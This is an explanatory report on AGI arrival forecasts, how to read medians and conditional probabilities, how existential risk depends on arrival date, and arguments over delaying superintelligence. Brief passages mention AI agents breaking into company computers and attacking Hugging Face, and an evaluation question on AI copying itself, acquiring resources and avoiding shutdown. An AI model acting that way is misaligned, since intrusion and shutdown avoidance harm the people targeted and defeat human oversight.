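Those missing researchers would probably have given earlier dates. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than the people at frontier companies. Company researchers see unreleased models, which may make them better informed, but they also have money and careers invested in fast progress.

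Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, because it has never happened. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a pattern in which forecasters place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked, though the evidence is limited. The last two answers fit this pattern, but those from 2016 and 2022, at 45 and 37 years, do not. If researchers still say in 2030 that AGI is "about 18 years" away, their forecasts will deserve much less trust.

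### Why tasks and occupations give different dates

AI Impacts also asked some respondents when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. They gave a 50 percent chance of this by 2164 in the 2022 survey, by 2116 in 2023 and by 2098 in 2024. The 2098 date is 56 years later than the date for machines doing every task.

An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every job, and the forecast date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Slow adoption doesn't explain why the forecast for occupations was later, because both questions were about what machines could do. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but the group's two forecasts can't both be right.

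AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, though wording and definitions probably contribute. "Every task" may make people think of things computers already do well, while "every occupation" may make them think of nurses, judges and priests. Respondents may also imagine the laws and customers that would keep people in those jobs, even though the question leaves these out. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the newsletter writer Zvi asked whether researchers really expected to have machines that were better at everything and then leave them unused for generations. He suspected they had not thought about it very hard.

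The 2042 date is the experts' answer to only one wording of the question, so a reader who quotes it should also quote 2098, their answer to the other. The range from 2048 to 2103 that AI Impacts recommends combines answers to both, which helps explain why it is so wide.

### Three more recent forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on shorter-term questions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. To count as AGI in the survey, a system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as the human labor it replaces, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

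The institute asked how likely it is that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert said 80 percent and, assuming it happens, gave 2050 as the median year. The superforecasters also said 80 percent, with a median year of 2047. These dates are for the panel's agreement, so they include any time the experts take to be convinced.

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has earlier dates for easier goals. On July 26, 2026, it listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". To count as weakly general, one system has to pass several tests, including a conversation test and an old video game. For the harder goal, it must also assemble a model car and hold a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as an AI. A system could pass all of these tests without being able to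 do a lawyer's job. Hadshar, who reviewed AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists the Metaculus dates from October 2022 as 2028 and 2040. In almost four years, the date for the harder goal moved eight years closer, while the date for the easier goal hardly changed.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, expects powerful AI much sooner and forecasts several milestones. The earliest is an automated coder, an AI so useful that the company developing it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using the AI for programming. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved the median date given by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from August 2026, moved the group's dates only slightly.

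In November the group moved its dates up much further. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi quotes its new forecast that a superhuman AI researcher, able to take over AI research, will probably arrive in 2027. The forecasters give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Eli Lifland, another member, had put his median for the AI researcher at about 2030. The group changed its forecast mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. Zvi agrees with the direction of the change but thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is slightly below 50 percent.

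| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every task | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | 50% by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms strong professionals in all mainly non-physical work | 50% by 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
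| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a list of difficult tests | Median October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

Definitions explain much of the difference between Metaculus and the researcher surveys, but much less of the difference between the expert panel and the AI Futures Project, because both forecast AI that can do nearly all office work. The panel's requirements on price and agreement might add a few years, but not twenty. The AI Futures Project had newer evidence, but it is a small group that already expected fast progress.

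Its forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Whether such forecasts come true therefore depends partly on how governments respond to them.

### What the expert panel's 2050 means

The panel's date is easy to misread because 2050 is the median only if AGI arrives before 2100. To get the overall chance by 2050, a reader has to multiply by the chance that it arrives before 2100 at all:

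P(AGI by 2050) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(by 2050, given arrival before 2100) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The experts therefore gave AGI about a 40 percent chance by 2050, not 50 percent. They also gave a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065, again assuming arrival before 2100. Multiplying these by 0.80 gives 20 percent by 2039 and 60 percent by 2065. The overall chance therefore reaches 50 percent between 2050 and 2065, and a straight line between the two points puts that year in the late 2050s.

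The result is approximate because the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median year. Suppose three forecasters give AGI a 40, 80 and 90 percent chance of arriving before 2100. If it does, they put the chance that it arrives by 2050 at 90, 20 and 50 percent. The medians are 80 and 50 percent, which multiply to 40 percent. But multiplying each forecaster's own two figures gives 36, 16 and 45 percent, with a median of 36 percent. An exact figure for the panel would require each expert's answers.

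### How much probability comes before 2035

Two people can have the same median forecast for AGI, such as 2050, and still disagree sharply about the next decade. Someone who is sure that AGI will arrive between 2045 and 2055 gives it no chance of arriving before 2035, while someone much less certain might give that a 20 percent chance.

The expert panel is closer to the uncertain person. If the probability rises evenly from zero in 2026 to 25 percent in 2039, it reaches about 17 percent by 2035. Multiplying that by 0.80 gives about 14 percent. If the probability rises more slowly at first, the result might be nearer 10 percent. Both results are estimates from the panel's published points, because the institute did not report a figure for 2035.

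Other forecasts with distant medians also give some chance of early arrival. In a 2022 tournament that Hadshar describes, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts predicted various risks, and some of them also gave dates for an advanced AI that could pass a long conversation test and several other tests. The experts' median was 2046, with a 5 percent chance of arrival before 2029. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 5 percent chance before 2035. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave high-level machine intelligence a median date of 2047 and a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2027.

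### What the trends in capability add

Forecasters can check their expectations against measured progress. METR estimates an AI model's time horizon, the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When the Forecasting Research Institute began its survey on April 20, 2026, the longest horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours, and the experts surveyed expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, 18 days after the survey began and before it closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The model reached 3.1 hours, which was already most of the increase the experts expected by the end of the year.

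A single model can be an outlier, so the longer trend is better evidence. METR reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the horizon at 50 percent success had doubled about every four months since 2023. At that rate, the 80 percent horizon would grow from about three hours to eight in roughly six months, by around November 2026. The median expert expected it to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Unless the trend slows sharply, both groups underestimated progress in software.

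Software tasks with automatic scoring differ from ordinary work, however. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's chart with data on how OpenAI uses AI internally. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. Naam argues that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks because the answers have to be marked right or wrong. METR recognizes this problem and is trying to make its tests more realistic.

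The evidence from inside Anthropic suggests the opposite. METR roughly estimates that progress there has doubled in speed, but would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old speed. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

That range makes a large difference to any forecast date. A milestone eight years away at the old speed would take about six years at 1.3 times that speed, four years at twice the speed, and under three years at three times the speed. If AI keeps speeding up its own development, the milestone could arrive even sooner than the shortest of these estimates. But progress could slow again if work that AI can't yet do becomes the bottleneck, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

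These trends are a good reason to think the 2024 survey's dates are too late, especially for AI that can do software work and research. They are weaker evidence about AI that can do every job, because nobody has measured a comparable trend for most jobs.

### Does a distant date excuse waiting?

In 2015 Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher then at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody lived on Mars, he argued, so nobody could say what the problem would look like or do useful work on it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied that if a more advanced alien civilization wrote to say it would reach Earth in 30 to 50 years, humanity would start preparing before the ships arrived.

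Russell is right that distance alone is a poor excuse for not preparing. The time left matters only relative to how long preparation takes. Suppose it takes ten years, a figure chosen only for illustration. If people start in 2027, they will be ready in 2037, and the panel's numbers imply about a 17 percent chance that AGI arrives first. If they start in 2040 and are ready in 2050, that chance rises to about 40 percent.

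His story also assumes more certainty than anyone has about AI. The aliens have announced they are coming, but the expert panel gives a 20 percent chance that AGI won't arrive before 2100. Early preparation can also be wasted if people prepare for the wrong danger. A safety researcher in 2015 could not have studied language models that break into other companies' computers, because none existed.

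That part of Ng's argument was stronger in 2015 than it is now. Developers can study the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and what they learn about monitoring and training is useful even if AGI is 40 years away. Ng's comparison is still a good objection to expensive preparations for systems that nobody can yet describe.

### Where readers go wrong

The most common mistake is to treat a median, or even the most likely year, as a deadline. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year, but his median was already 2028, and others in the group behind *AI 2027* had later medians. The post suggests reading the scenario as a fast one, at about the 80th percentile.

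Many readers took the AI 2027 scenario as a prediction for a fixed date. In November 2025, after Kokotajlo had moved his dates later, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus concluded in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming in 2027. The following month, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In Romania, Antena 3 told readers in *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* that the end was coming later and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. Less than a year later, the AI Futures Project's forecasters again thought a major milestone was likely in 2027.

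Marcus may turn out to be right about 2027, but he was wrong to treat a later median as proof. A forecaster whose median is 2030 may still give 2027 a substantial chance. Words such as "postponed" and "on schedule" are signs of this mistake. One missed median doesn't show that a forecaster was wrong either, because someone whose median is 2034 gives a 50 percent chance that AGI won't have arrived by then.

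Headlines can also make an early possibility sound like an expectation. The headline of *'I was seriously wrong'*, a November article by Croxton (2026), says that according to experts superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". People who put the chance of that at 10 percent could agree with the headline, as could people who put it at 90 percent.

Mixing definitions causes just as much confusion. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 20.5 percent chance that Nick Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2050. A follow-up survey asked about AI that could cheaply replace all human labor or transform the world as profoundly, and they gave that a 13 percent chance by 2070. When the definition was instead growth of more than 15 percent in the world economy in one year, their forecast for 2070 was only 3.8 percent. More people answered the follow-up, so the groups aren't identical,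 but calling all three numbers "the chance of AGI" would still be misleading.

By October 2026, some researchers thought AGI had already arrived. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a poll of 103 researchers by the website Cybernews, which defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22 percent said it existed, and another 24 percent expected it within two years. Over half said it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The poll is too small to count for much, but it shows that people can agree about what today's systems do but disagree about whether to call them AGI. Writing the definition next to each date before comparing forecasts usually reveals this kind of disagreement.

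Finally, people ignore the early tail, the smaller probability that AI arrives well before the median date. An official who hears "2050" and schedules the first safety review for 2045 makes this mistake, because the panel's answers imply about a one in three chance that AGI arrives by then. The late tail matters too. Zvi thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than we would have if AI arrived in 2027, but also if it assumes that everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback if AI takes longer.

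## Working out how the risk changes with the arrival date

To turn an arrival forecast into an estimate of risk, a reader also needs the conditional risk, which is the probability of an existential catastrophe given that AGI arrives in a particular period. Multiplying the chance of arrival by the conditional risk for each period, and adding up the results, gives the total:

Total risk = Σ P(AGI arrives in period *i*) × P(catastrophe, given arrival in period *i*)

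The periods must not overlap, and their probabilities plus the chance that AGI never arrives must add up to 100 percent. That chance adds nothing to the total risk, because AGI that never arrives can't cause a catastrophe.

People often confuse conditional and total risks when they quote them. Carlsmith's 5 percent is a total risk, and the conditional risk, assuming people can build the systems he worries about by 2070, is about 8 percent.

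### A worked example

In 2022 Eli Lifland, now with the AI Futures Project, noticed that many surveys had asked how likely an AI catastrophe was or when AGI would arrive, but none he knew of had asked how the risk depended on the arrival date. He invited forecasts on an online forum and gave his own in *Forecasting thread* (2022). He put the overall risk at about 50 percent and divided the other 50 points among three ways of succeeding: 10 for alignment turning out to be fairly easy, 20 for researchers solving it through hard technical work, and 20 for the same work with a lot of help from governments and companies that slowed development. He thought extra time would matter most to the researchers working without that help, so his estimate of the risk falls only slowly as the arrival date gets later.

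Metaculus soon posted its own version of his question, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022). In November 2025, it showed figures that start lower than Lifland's and fall much faster. They are probably the combined forecast of the site's users, but Metaculus does not label them as such, so they serve here mainly as an example of a steep decline. The table combines both sets of conditional risks with Lifland's arrival dates.

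| AGI arrives | Chance of arrival | Conditional risk (Lifland) | Adds to total | Conditional risk (Metaculus) | Adds to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2025–2029 | 8% | 60% | 4.80 | 50% | 4.00 |
| 2030–2039 | 28% | 55% | 15.40 | 28% | 7.84 |
| 2040–2059 | 25% | 50% | 12.50 | 16% | 4.00 |
| 2060 or later | 38% | 45% | 17.10 | 15% | 5.70 |
| Total | 100% | | 50.45% | | 22.04% |

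Both forecasts are far less precise than their decimals. Lifland started from a total of about 50 percent and chose figures to fit it, so the sum is a check that his opinions are consistent, not new evidence for them. His arrival dates also include no chance that AGI never arrives. If 10 of the 38 points in the last row were assigned to "never", his total would fall to about 46 percent, and the Metaculus total to between 20 and 21 percent.

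### What happens when the dates move earlier

The period before 2025 has passed without AGI, so its 1 percent no longer applies. Removing it and scaling up the other periods barely changes the totals, which become 50.3 and 21.8 percent. Many forecasters also now expect AGI earlier than Lifland did in 2022, which matters much more.

Suppose someone gives AGI a 40 percent chance of arriving before 2030, 40 percent in the 2030s, 12 percent between 2040 and 2059, and 8 percent later. These figures are invented, but they would suit a reader who takes the fastest forecasts in the previous section seriously without fully believing them. Weighting Lifland's conditional risks by these probabilities gives an overall risk of 24 + 22 + 6 + 3.6, or about 56 percent. The Metaculus risks give 20 + 11.2 + 1.9 + 1.2, or about 34 percent.

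The same change in dates raises Lifland's total by about a tenth and the Metaculus total by more than half. Moving one percentage point of arrival probability from after 2060 to before 2030 adds 0.15 points to Lifland's total, because he puts the risk at 45 percent if AGI arrives after 2060 and 60 percent if it arrives before 2030. The Metaculus figures are 15 and 50 percent, so the same move adds 0.35 points. Someone who thought AGI was equally dangerous whenever it came should change their total in response to news about timelines only if the news changed the chance of AGI arriving at all.

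| Arrival dates | Total with Lifland's conditional risks | Total with Metaculus' conditional risks |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, 2022 | 50% | 22% |
| Earlier dates (invented) | 56% | 34% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, 2026 | 40% | 16% |

The last row uses the dates from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Linear interpolation between its published points gives the chance that AGI arrives in each period as roughly 5 percent before 2030, 15 percent in the 2030s, 33 percent from 2040 to 2059 and 27 percent from 2060 to 2099. The remaining 20 percent is the chance that AGI does not arrive this century, which explains much of the difference from the row above. The match is only approximate because the panel's definition of AGI is probably not the one Lifland or Metaculus users had in mind.

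A reader who updates the arrival dates should also reconsider the conditional risks, which Lifland chose before ChatGPT existed. Keeping them unchanged assumes that we have learned nothing about how dangerous AGI would be in 2029 from four years of safety research and incidents like the Hugging Face break-in.

### Why a later arrival might be safer

Both sets of figures fall because forecasters expect people to make some use of the extra years. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) tries to estimate how much safety research would achieve. McAleese thought a superintelligence built without that research might have at least a 90 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Ord had put the risk from AI over the century at 10 percent, but he assumed humanity would work hard to reduce it. McAleese chose 50 percent as the risk if superintelligence had arrived in 2022, and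 guessed that each further year of research would remove about one percentage point. At that rate, alignment would take about 50 years to solve.

He calls these estimates very uncertain, and progress may not be steady. Researchers usually solve the easiest problems first, which would slow later progress. But there may be more researchers by then, and their work should become more relevant as superintelligence gets closer, because they can experiment on systems that resemble it. A year of research just before superintelligence arrives could therefore be worth more than a year decades earlier.

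More time may also bring more warnings. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of his views, people now have to extrapolate to see why advanced AI could be dangerous, but later they will be able to see it from what existing systems can do. Ord thinks this could eventually persuade even the United States and China to agree not to build superintelligence. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are modest evidence for his view, since the company stopped training only after its agents had attacked somebody.

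Ord's argument depends on gradual progress more than on a late date. If AI suddenly began to improve itself in 2045, people might get no more warning than they would in 2027. A sudden jump would also intensify the race between companies. When progress is steady, a company that is a year behind stays about a year behind, but the first to achieve rapid self-improvement could soon be many years ahead.

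If AI arrives later, governments could use the extra time to write better laws and train people to enforce them. But institutions can also get worse. Experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* give about a 25 percent chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Lifland was unsure whether later arrival would help with cooperation, because the leading AI companies by then might not care about alignment.

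### Why it might not be

Computers keep getting cheaper while people wait for superintelligence. McAleese worries about a hardware overhang, in which powerful computers are plentiful before anyone knows how to build superintelligence with them. If only a few rich companies can afford to build it, governments can at least find and inspect them. Once many organizations can afford it, some will have no safety staff, and an agreement among all of them will be harder to reach. In the worst case, anyone could build superintelligence on a home computer.

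Large companies could spend so much on hardware that one of them builds advanced AI before small ones can compete, but AI would then arrive sooner, leaving less time for research. Slowing the progress of chips would avoid both problems, but chip manufacturers have strong reasons to keep improving their products.

Political conditions could also deteriorate. McAleese notes that a war between great powers might not threaten humanity's survival directly but could make cooperation on AI impossible and encourage reckless development. Someone who expects US-China relations to worsen for decades may reasonably think an agreement is easier to reach now than in 2050.

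Finally, humanity faces other dangers while it waits, and an aligned superintelligence could protect people from many of them. To compare these with the danger from AI, McAleese borrows a distinction from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike or nuclear war, builds up each year that the world remains vulnerable to it. A step risk comes all at once, when people do something dangerous such as switching on the first superintelligence, and it is over if that goes well.

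### How long would be worth waiting?

Ord's estimates of existential risk suggest that the yearly dangers are small. He puts all natural dangers combined at 1 in 10,000 per century, and nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at about 1 in 1,000 each. McAleese calculates that these state risks total about 0.003 percent a year, roughly 1/300 of the one-percentage-point yearly reduction in AI risk he expects from safety research. If these were the only other dangers, waiting 1,000 years would expose humanity to about a 3 percent risk from them.

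New technologies are a bigger problem. Ord puts the risk this century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers, and 1 in 50 for other human-made ones. Together these total about 8 percent, nearly as much as his 10 percent for AI. McAleese regards this as the strongest argument for developing superintelligence sooner. If it comes first, humanity has to survive the danger it poses but then has its help with the rest, whereas if it comes last, humanity has to survive all of the dangers in turn.

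Waiting is still better by McAleese's own numbers. An 8 percent risk spread evenly over a century is less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, while safety research supposedly removes a whole point a year. This changes only when research slows down, which he expects to happen eventually.

A simple rule shows when that happens. Let *r* be the present risk from AI, *k* the share of that risk that another year of research removes, and *h* the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity first. Waiting a year reduces the AI risk by *k* × *r*. It also exposes the good outcome, which has a chance of 1 − *r*, to the yearly danger *h*. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

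*k* × *r* > *h* × (1 − *r*), which is the same as *r* > *h* / (*h* + *k*)

With Ord's figures, *h* is about 0.09 percent. If research removes 2 percent of the remaining risk each year, humanity should wait until the risk has fallen to about 4 percent. Starting from 50 percent, that would take about 120 years. The 2 percent rate is invented, but from that starting point it initially matches McAleese's one percentage point a year. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* makes a similar comparison, and its author was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

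### Bostrom's case for a shorter wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive now and reaches a much less cautious answer. Almost none of them would benefit from a superintelligence that arrived in 120 years.

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. The patient may die during the operation but will certainly die without it. Bostrom rejects the comparison to Russian roulette, in which a person who doesn't play is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them, including aging.

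His simplest model assumes that an average person has 40 years left. If a successful superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, the average person could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately, with a chance *x* of killing everyone, increases life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 97%

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the same calculation would give a limit of 33 percent. The 97 percent figure is the risk at which launching stops increasing life expectancy compared with never launching, and Bostrom does not offer it as an acceptable risk.

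People can also launch later, so he asks how long they should wait. The rule in the previous section gives a rough version of his answer. For an individual with 40 years left, the yearly danger of waiting is about 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent, instead of 0.09 percent. The table starts from an AI risk of 50 percent.

| Whose survival counts | Research removes 2% of the remaining risk a year | Research removes 10% a year |
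|---|---|---|
| Humanity's | Wait about 120 years, until the risk is about 4% | Wait about 40 years, until it is about 1% |
| An average living person's | Launch at once, at 50% | Wait about nine years, until it is about 20% |

Bostrom's more detailed models follow the same pattern. Unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow, the best delay is usually less than ten years. An early launch is favored if safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because a short wait is enough. The best delay gets longer if people care less about the distant future, or if they value the thousandth year of life less than the fiftieth. It gets shorter if society gives extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor, who have less to lose and less time to wait.

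Bostrom also considers when to wait. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI and before they release it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months or years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Once tests can reveal how dangerous a system is, he recommends that developers release it sooner if it keeps passing and keep working on it if it fails, rather than fix a release date in advance.

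In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström finds Bostrom's support for acceleration abhorrent in the present circumstances. He is 58, and thinks the race towards superintelligence threatens his chances of reaching 65. His objection points to the fact, hidden by an average, that a launch exposes everyone to the gamble, including people who would refuse it.

The larger omission is future generations. Bostrom notes that if they count too, even very long delays can be best. According to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he had planned to analyze the timing that would minimize existential risk but left this for future work. In the LessWrong discussion, he added that he would not endorse the paper's narrow stance all things considered. The paper therefore argues well that delay would lead to deaths, but it is a poor argument for accepting a 50 percent chance of extinction.

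### A dangerous early arrival doesn't prove that delay would help

In the Metaculus forecast, the conditional risk is 50 percent for arrival between 2025 and 2029 and 28 percent for arrival in the 2030s. These futures differ in more than the arrival date, so we can't conclude that a delay of a few years would cut the risk by 22 points.

Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all possible futures are reckless, with companies racing each other, and half are careful. AGI has a 60 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in reckless futures and a 10 percent chance in careful ones, whenever it arrives. Recklessness also speeds up development, so AGI arrives before 2030 in 80 percent of reckless futures but only 20 percent of careful ones. Because the two kinds of future are equally likely, 80 percent of the futures with early arrival are reckless, as are 20 percent of those with late arrival.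 The risk is therefore 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10, or 50 percent, if AGI arrives early, and 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 10, or 20 percent, if it arrives late. Both forecasts would be correct, but delaying AGI would not reduce the risk, because reckless companies would still be reckless when it arrived.

Surgery statistics have the same problem. Patients who have emergency operations die more often than those who have planned ones, mainly because they are sicker, and postponing their operations would not save them.

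Real forecasts probably reflect both the effect of time and other differences between futures where AI arrives early and those where it arrives late. The 22-point drop on Metaculus is between periods whose midpoints are seven and a half years apart, so it averages about three points a year. That is three times the reduction McAleese expected from a year of safety research. Lifland's five-point drop averages about 0.7 points a year. Neither average measures how much a deliberate delay would reduce the risk.

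A delay could also do more good than these figures indicate, if it came when researchers had the actual system to study and they used the time well. But it could also do harm, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another one when it is needed. An exemption for national security could push the work into secret military programs. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI could advance explosively when it ends. The effect of a delay therefore depends on how people bring it about and how they use the time, which matters for the proposals to slow AI discussed in a later section.

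### How likely forecasters think extinction is

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Hadshar describes, is still the most careful attempt to get numerical estimates from skeptics as well as worried experts. Forecasters worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and could win prizes for good ones. The tournament counted any fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction and defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of people within five years.

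| Event caused by AI | Forecasters (median) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts' estimate of extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but only about eight times for 2100. The extinction figures come from 88 superforecasters and just 29 AI experts. (Hadshar's introduction counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts of all kinds, but has probably swapped the two numbers.)

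Different timelines explain only part of the disagreement. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and the experts raised theirs from 2 percent to 6 percent. Under this shared assumption, the experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters'.

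The formula gives a check on the superforecasters' figures, though only a rough one because it multiplies medians. They put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13 percent. Multiplying that by 1 percent gives 0.13 percent, somewhat more than half of their total. The rest would have to come from AGI that arrives after 2070 or from less capable AI.

It is unclear which group deserves more trust, because nobody has tested superforecasters on events decades away. The tournament also rewarded people for predicting others' forecasts, and those who did this best gave even lower estimates of extinction. This is only weak evidence that the low estimates are right, because the superforecasters did better mainly at predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together.

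When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among different existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters had given low estimates of its risk.

### What AI researchers say

AI Impacts' surveys cover a broader outcome than the tournament did. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) quotes the wording as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the newest survey, from December 2024, the median answer was 10 percent, twice the figure from a year earlier. Portfolio reports that the mean was higher, at 18.3 percent, because some researchers gave very high answers. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

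A researcher who expects machines to take permanent control while people live on could give a high answer and still think extinction unlikely, so it would be wrong to report the result as "AI researchers see a 10 percent chance of extinction". The main question also sets no deadline, so its answers can't be compared directly with the tournament's figures for 2100.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* asked 241 models from 33 developers the same question. The paper warns that their answers probably reflect both their training data, which include published surveys of experts, and the choices developers made in aligning them. A model that gives the same figure as the researchers may therefore be repeating them rather than providing a second opinion.

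Another recent survey reports much higher probabilities, but for much smaller disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI and judged that 18 of them each had a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business continued as usual. A catastrophic outcome could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, whereas in the tournament it meant about 800 million deaths. The survey's 10 percent and the tournament's 0.35 percent for the same year therefore refer to events that differ in size by a factor of hundreds.

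### Why the two camps stayed apart

The Forecasting Research Institute later tested whether more discussion would bring the two sides closer to agreement. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), it gathered 22 people, some worried about AI and some skeptical. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters. The participants read and debated each other's arguments and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. At the end, the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent.

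The institute found that the two groups expected fairly similar things from AI in the next few years but disagreed about the longer term and about what to assume when there is little evidence. It found little sign that misunderstanding caused the disagreement. The skeptics thought that a claim as extraordinary as human extinction needed very strong evidence, and they expected change to be slow enough for people to respond. The worried group thought that creating something more capable than humans was dangerous unless someone could show otherwise.

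One of the best questions the participants found was whether an evaluator such as METR would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. This is one of the abilities that the argument about loss of control depends on, but the participants expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

The two groups' estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The skeptics put the chance that AI would severely harm humanity at 30 percent, and the worried group put it at 40 percent. Severe harm included large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction, so in giving 30 percent the skeptics were not accepting the other side's view of extinction. But their estimate suggests that many of them doubt AI will cause a disaster this century more than they doubt it ever could.

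## Finding the present choices that will still matter later

Most decisions people make about AI in 2026 will soon stop mattering, but some will still limit what people can do when much more powerful AI arrives, whether in 2030 or 2060. Social scientists call this path dependence, meaning that early decisions make some later options easier and others harder or impossible.

### How a decision can outlast its circumstances

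Precedents are the simplest example of early choices that last. New York and Illinois borrowed California's definition of a catastrophe for their own AI laws, and a legislature that now prefers a different threshold has to explain why. Institutions also last, because they have staff, budgets and legal powers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments set up in 1957, still inspects nuclear plants.

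Technical standards last because other people build on them. The Great Western Railway opened in 1838 with rails about seven feet apart, while most British lines used a narrower gauge. It didn't finish converting to the narrower gauge until 1892, because it had to change its track and its trains. If AI companies settle on one way of recording what their agents do, auditors will write software that depends on it, and anything missing from the records will be hard to add later.

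A decision can also create interests that work for or against it. Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) gives the example of American limits on selling advanced chips to China. These limits may hold China back if powerful AI arrives soon, but they also push China to build its own chip industry, which by 2035 would have had 13 years to improve.

A single deception can destroy trust that rivals took years to build. Some acts are also impossible to reverse, such as releasing an AI model that thousands of people then download.

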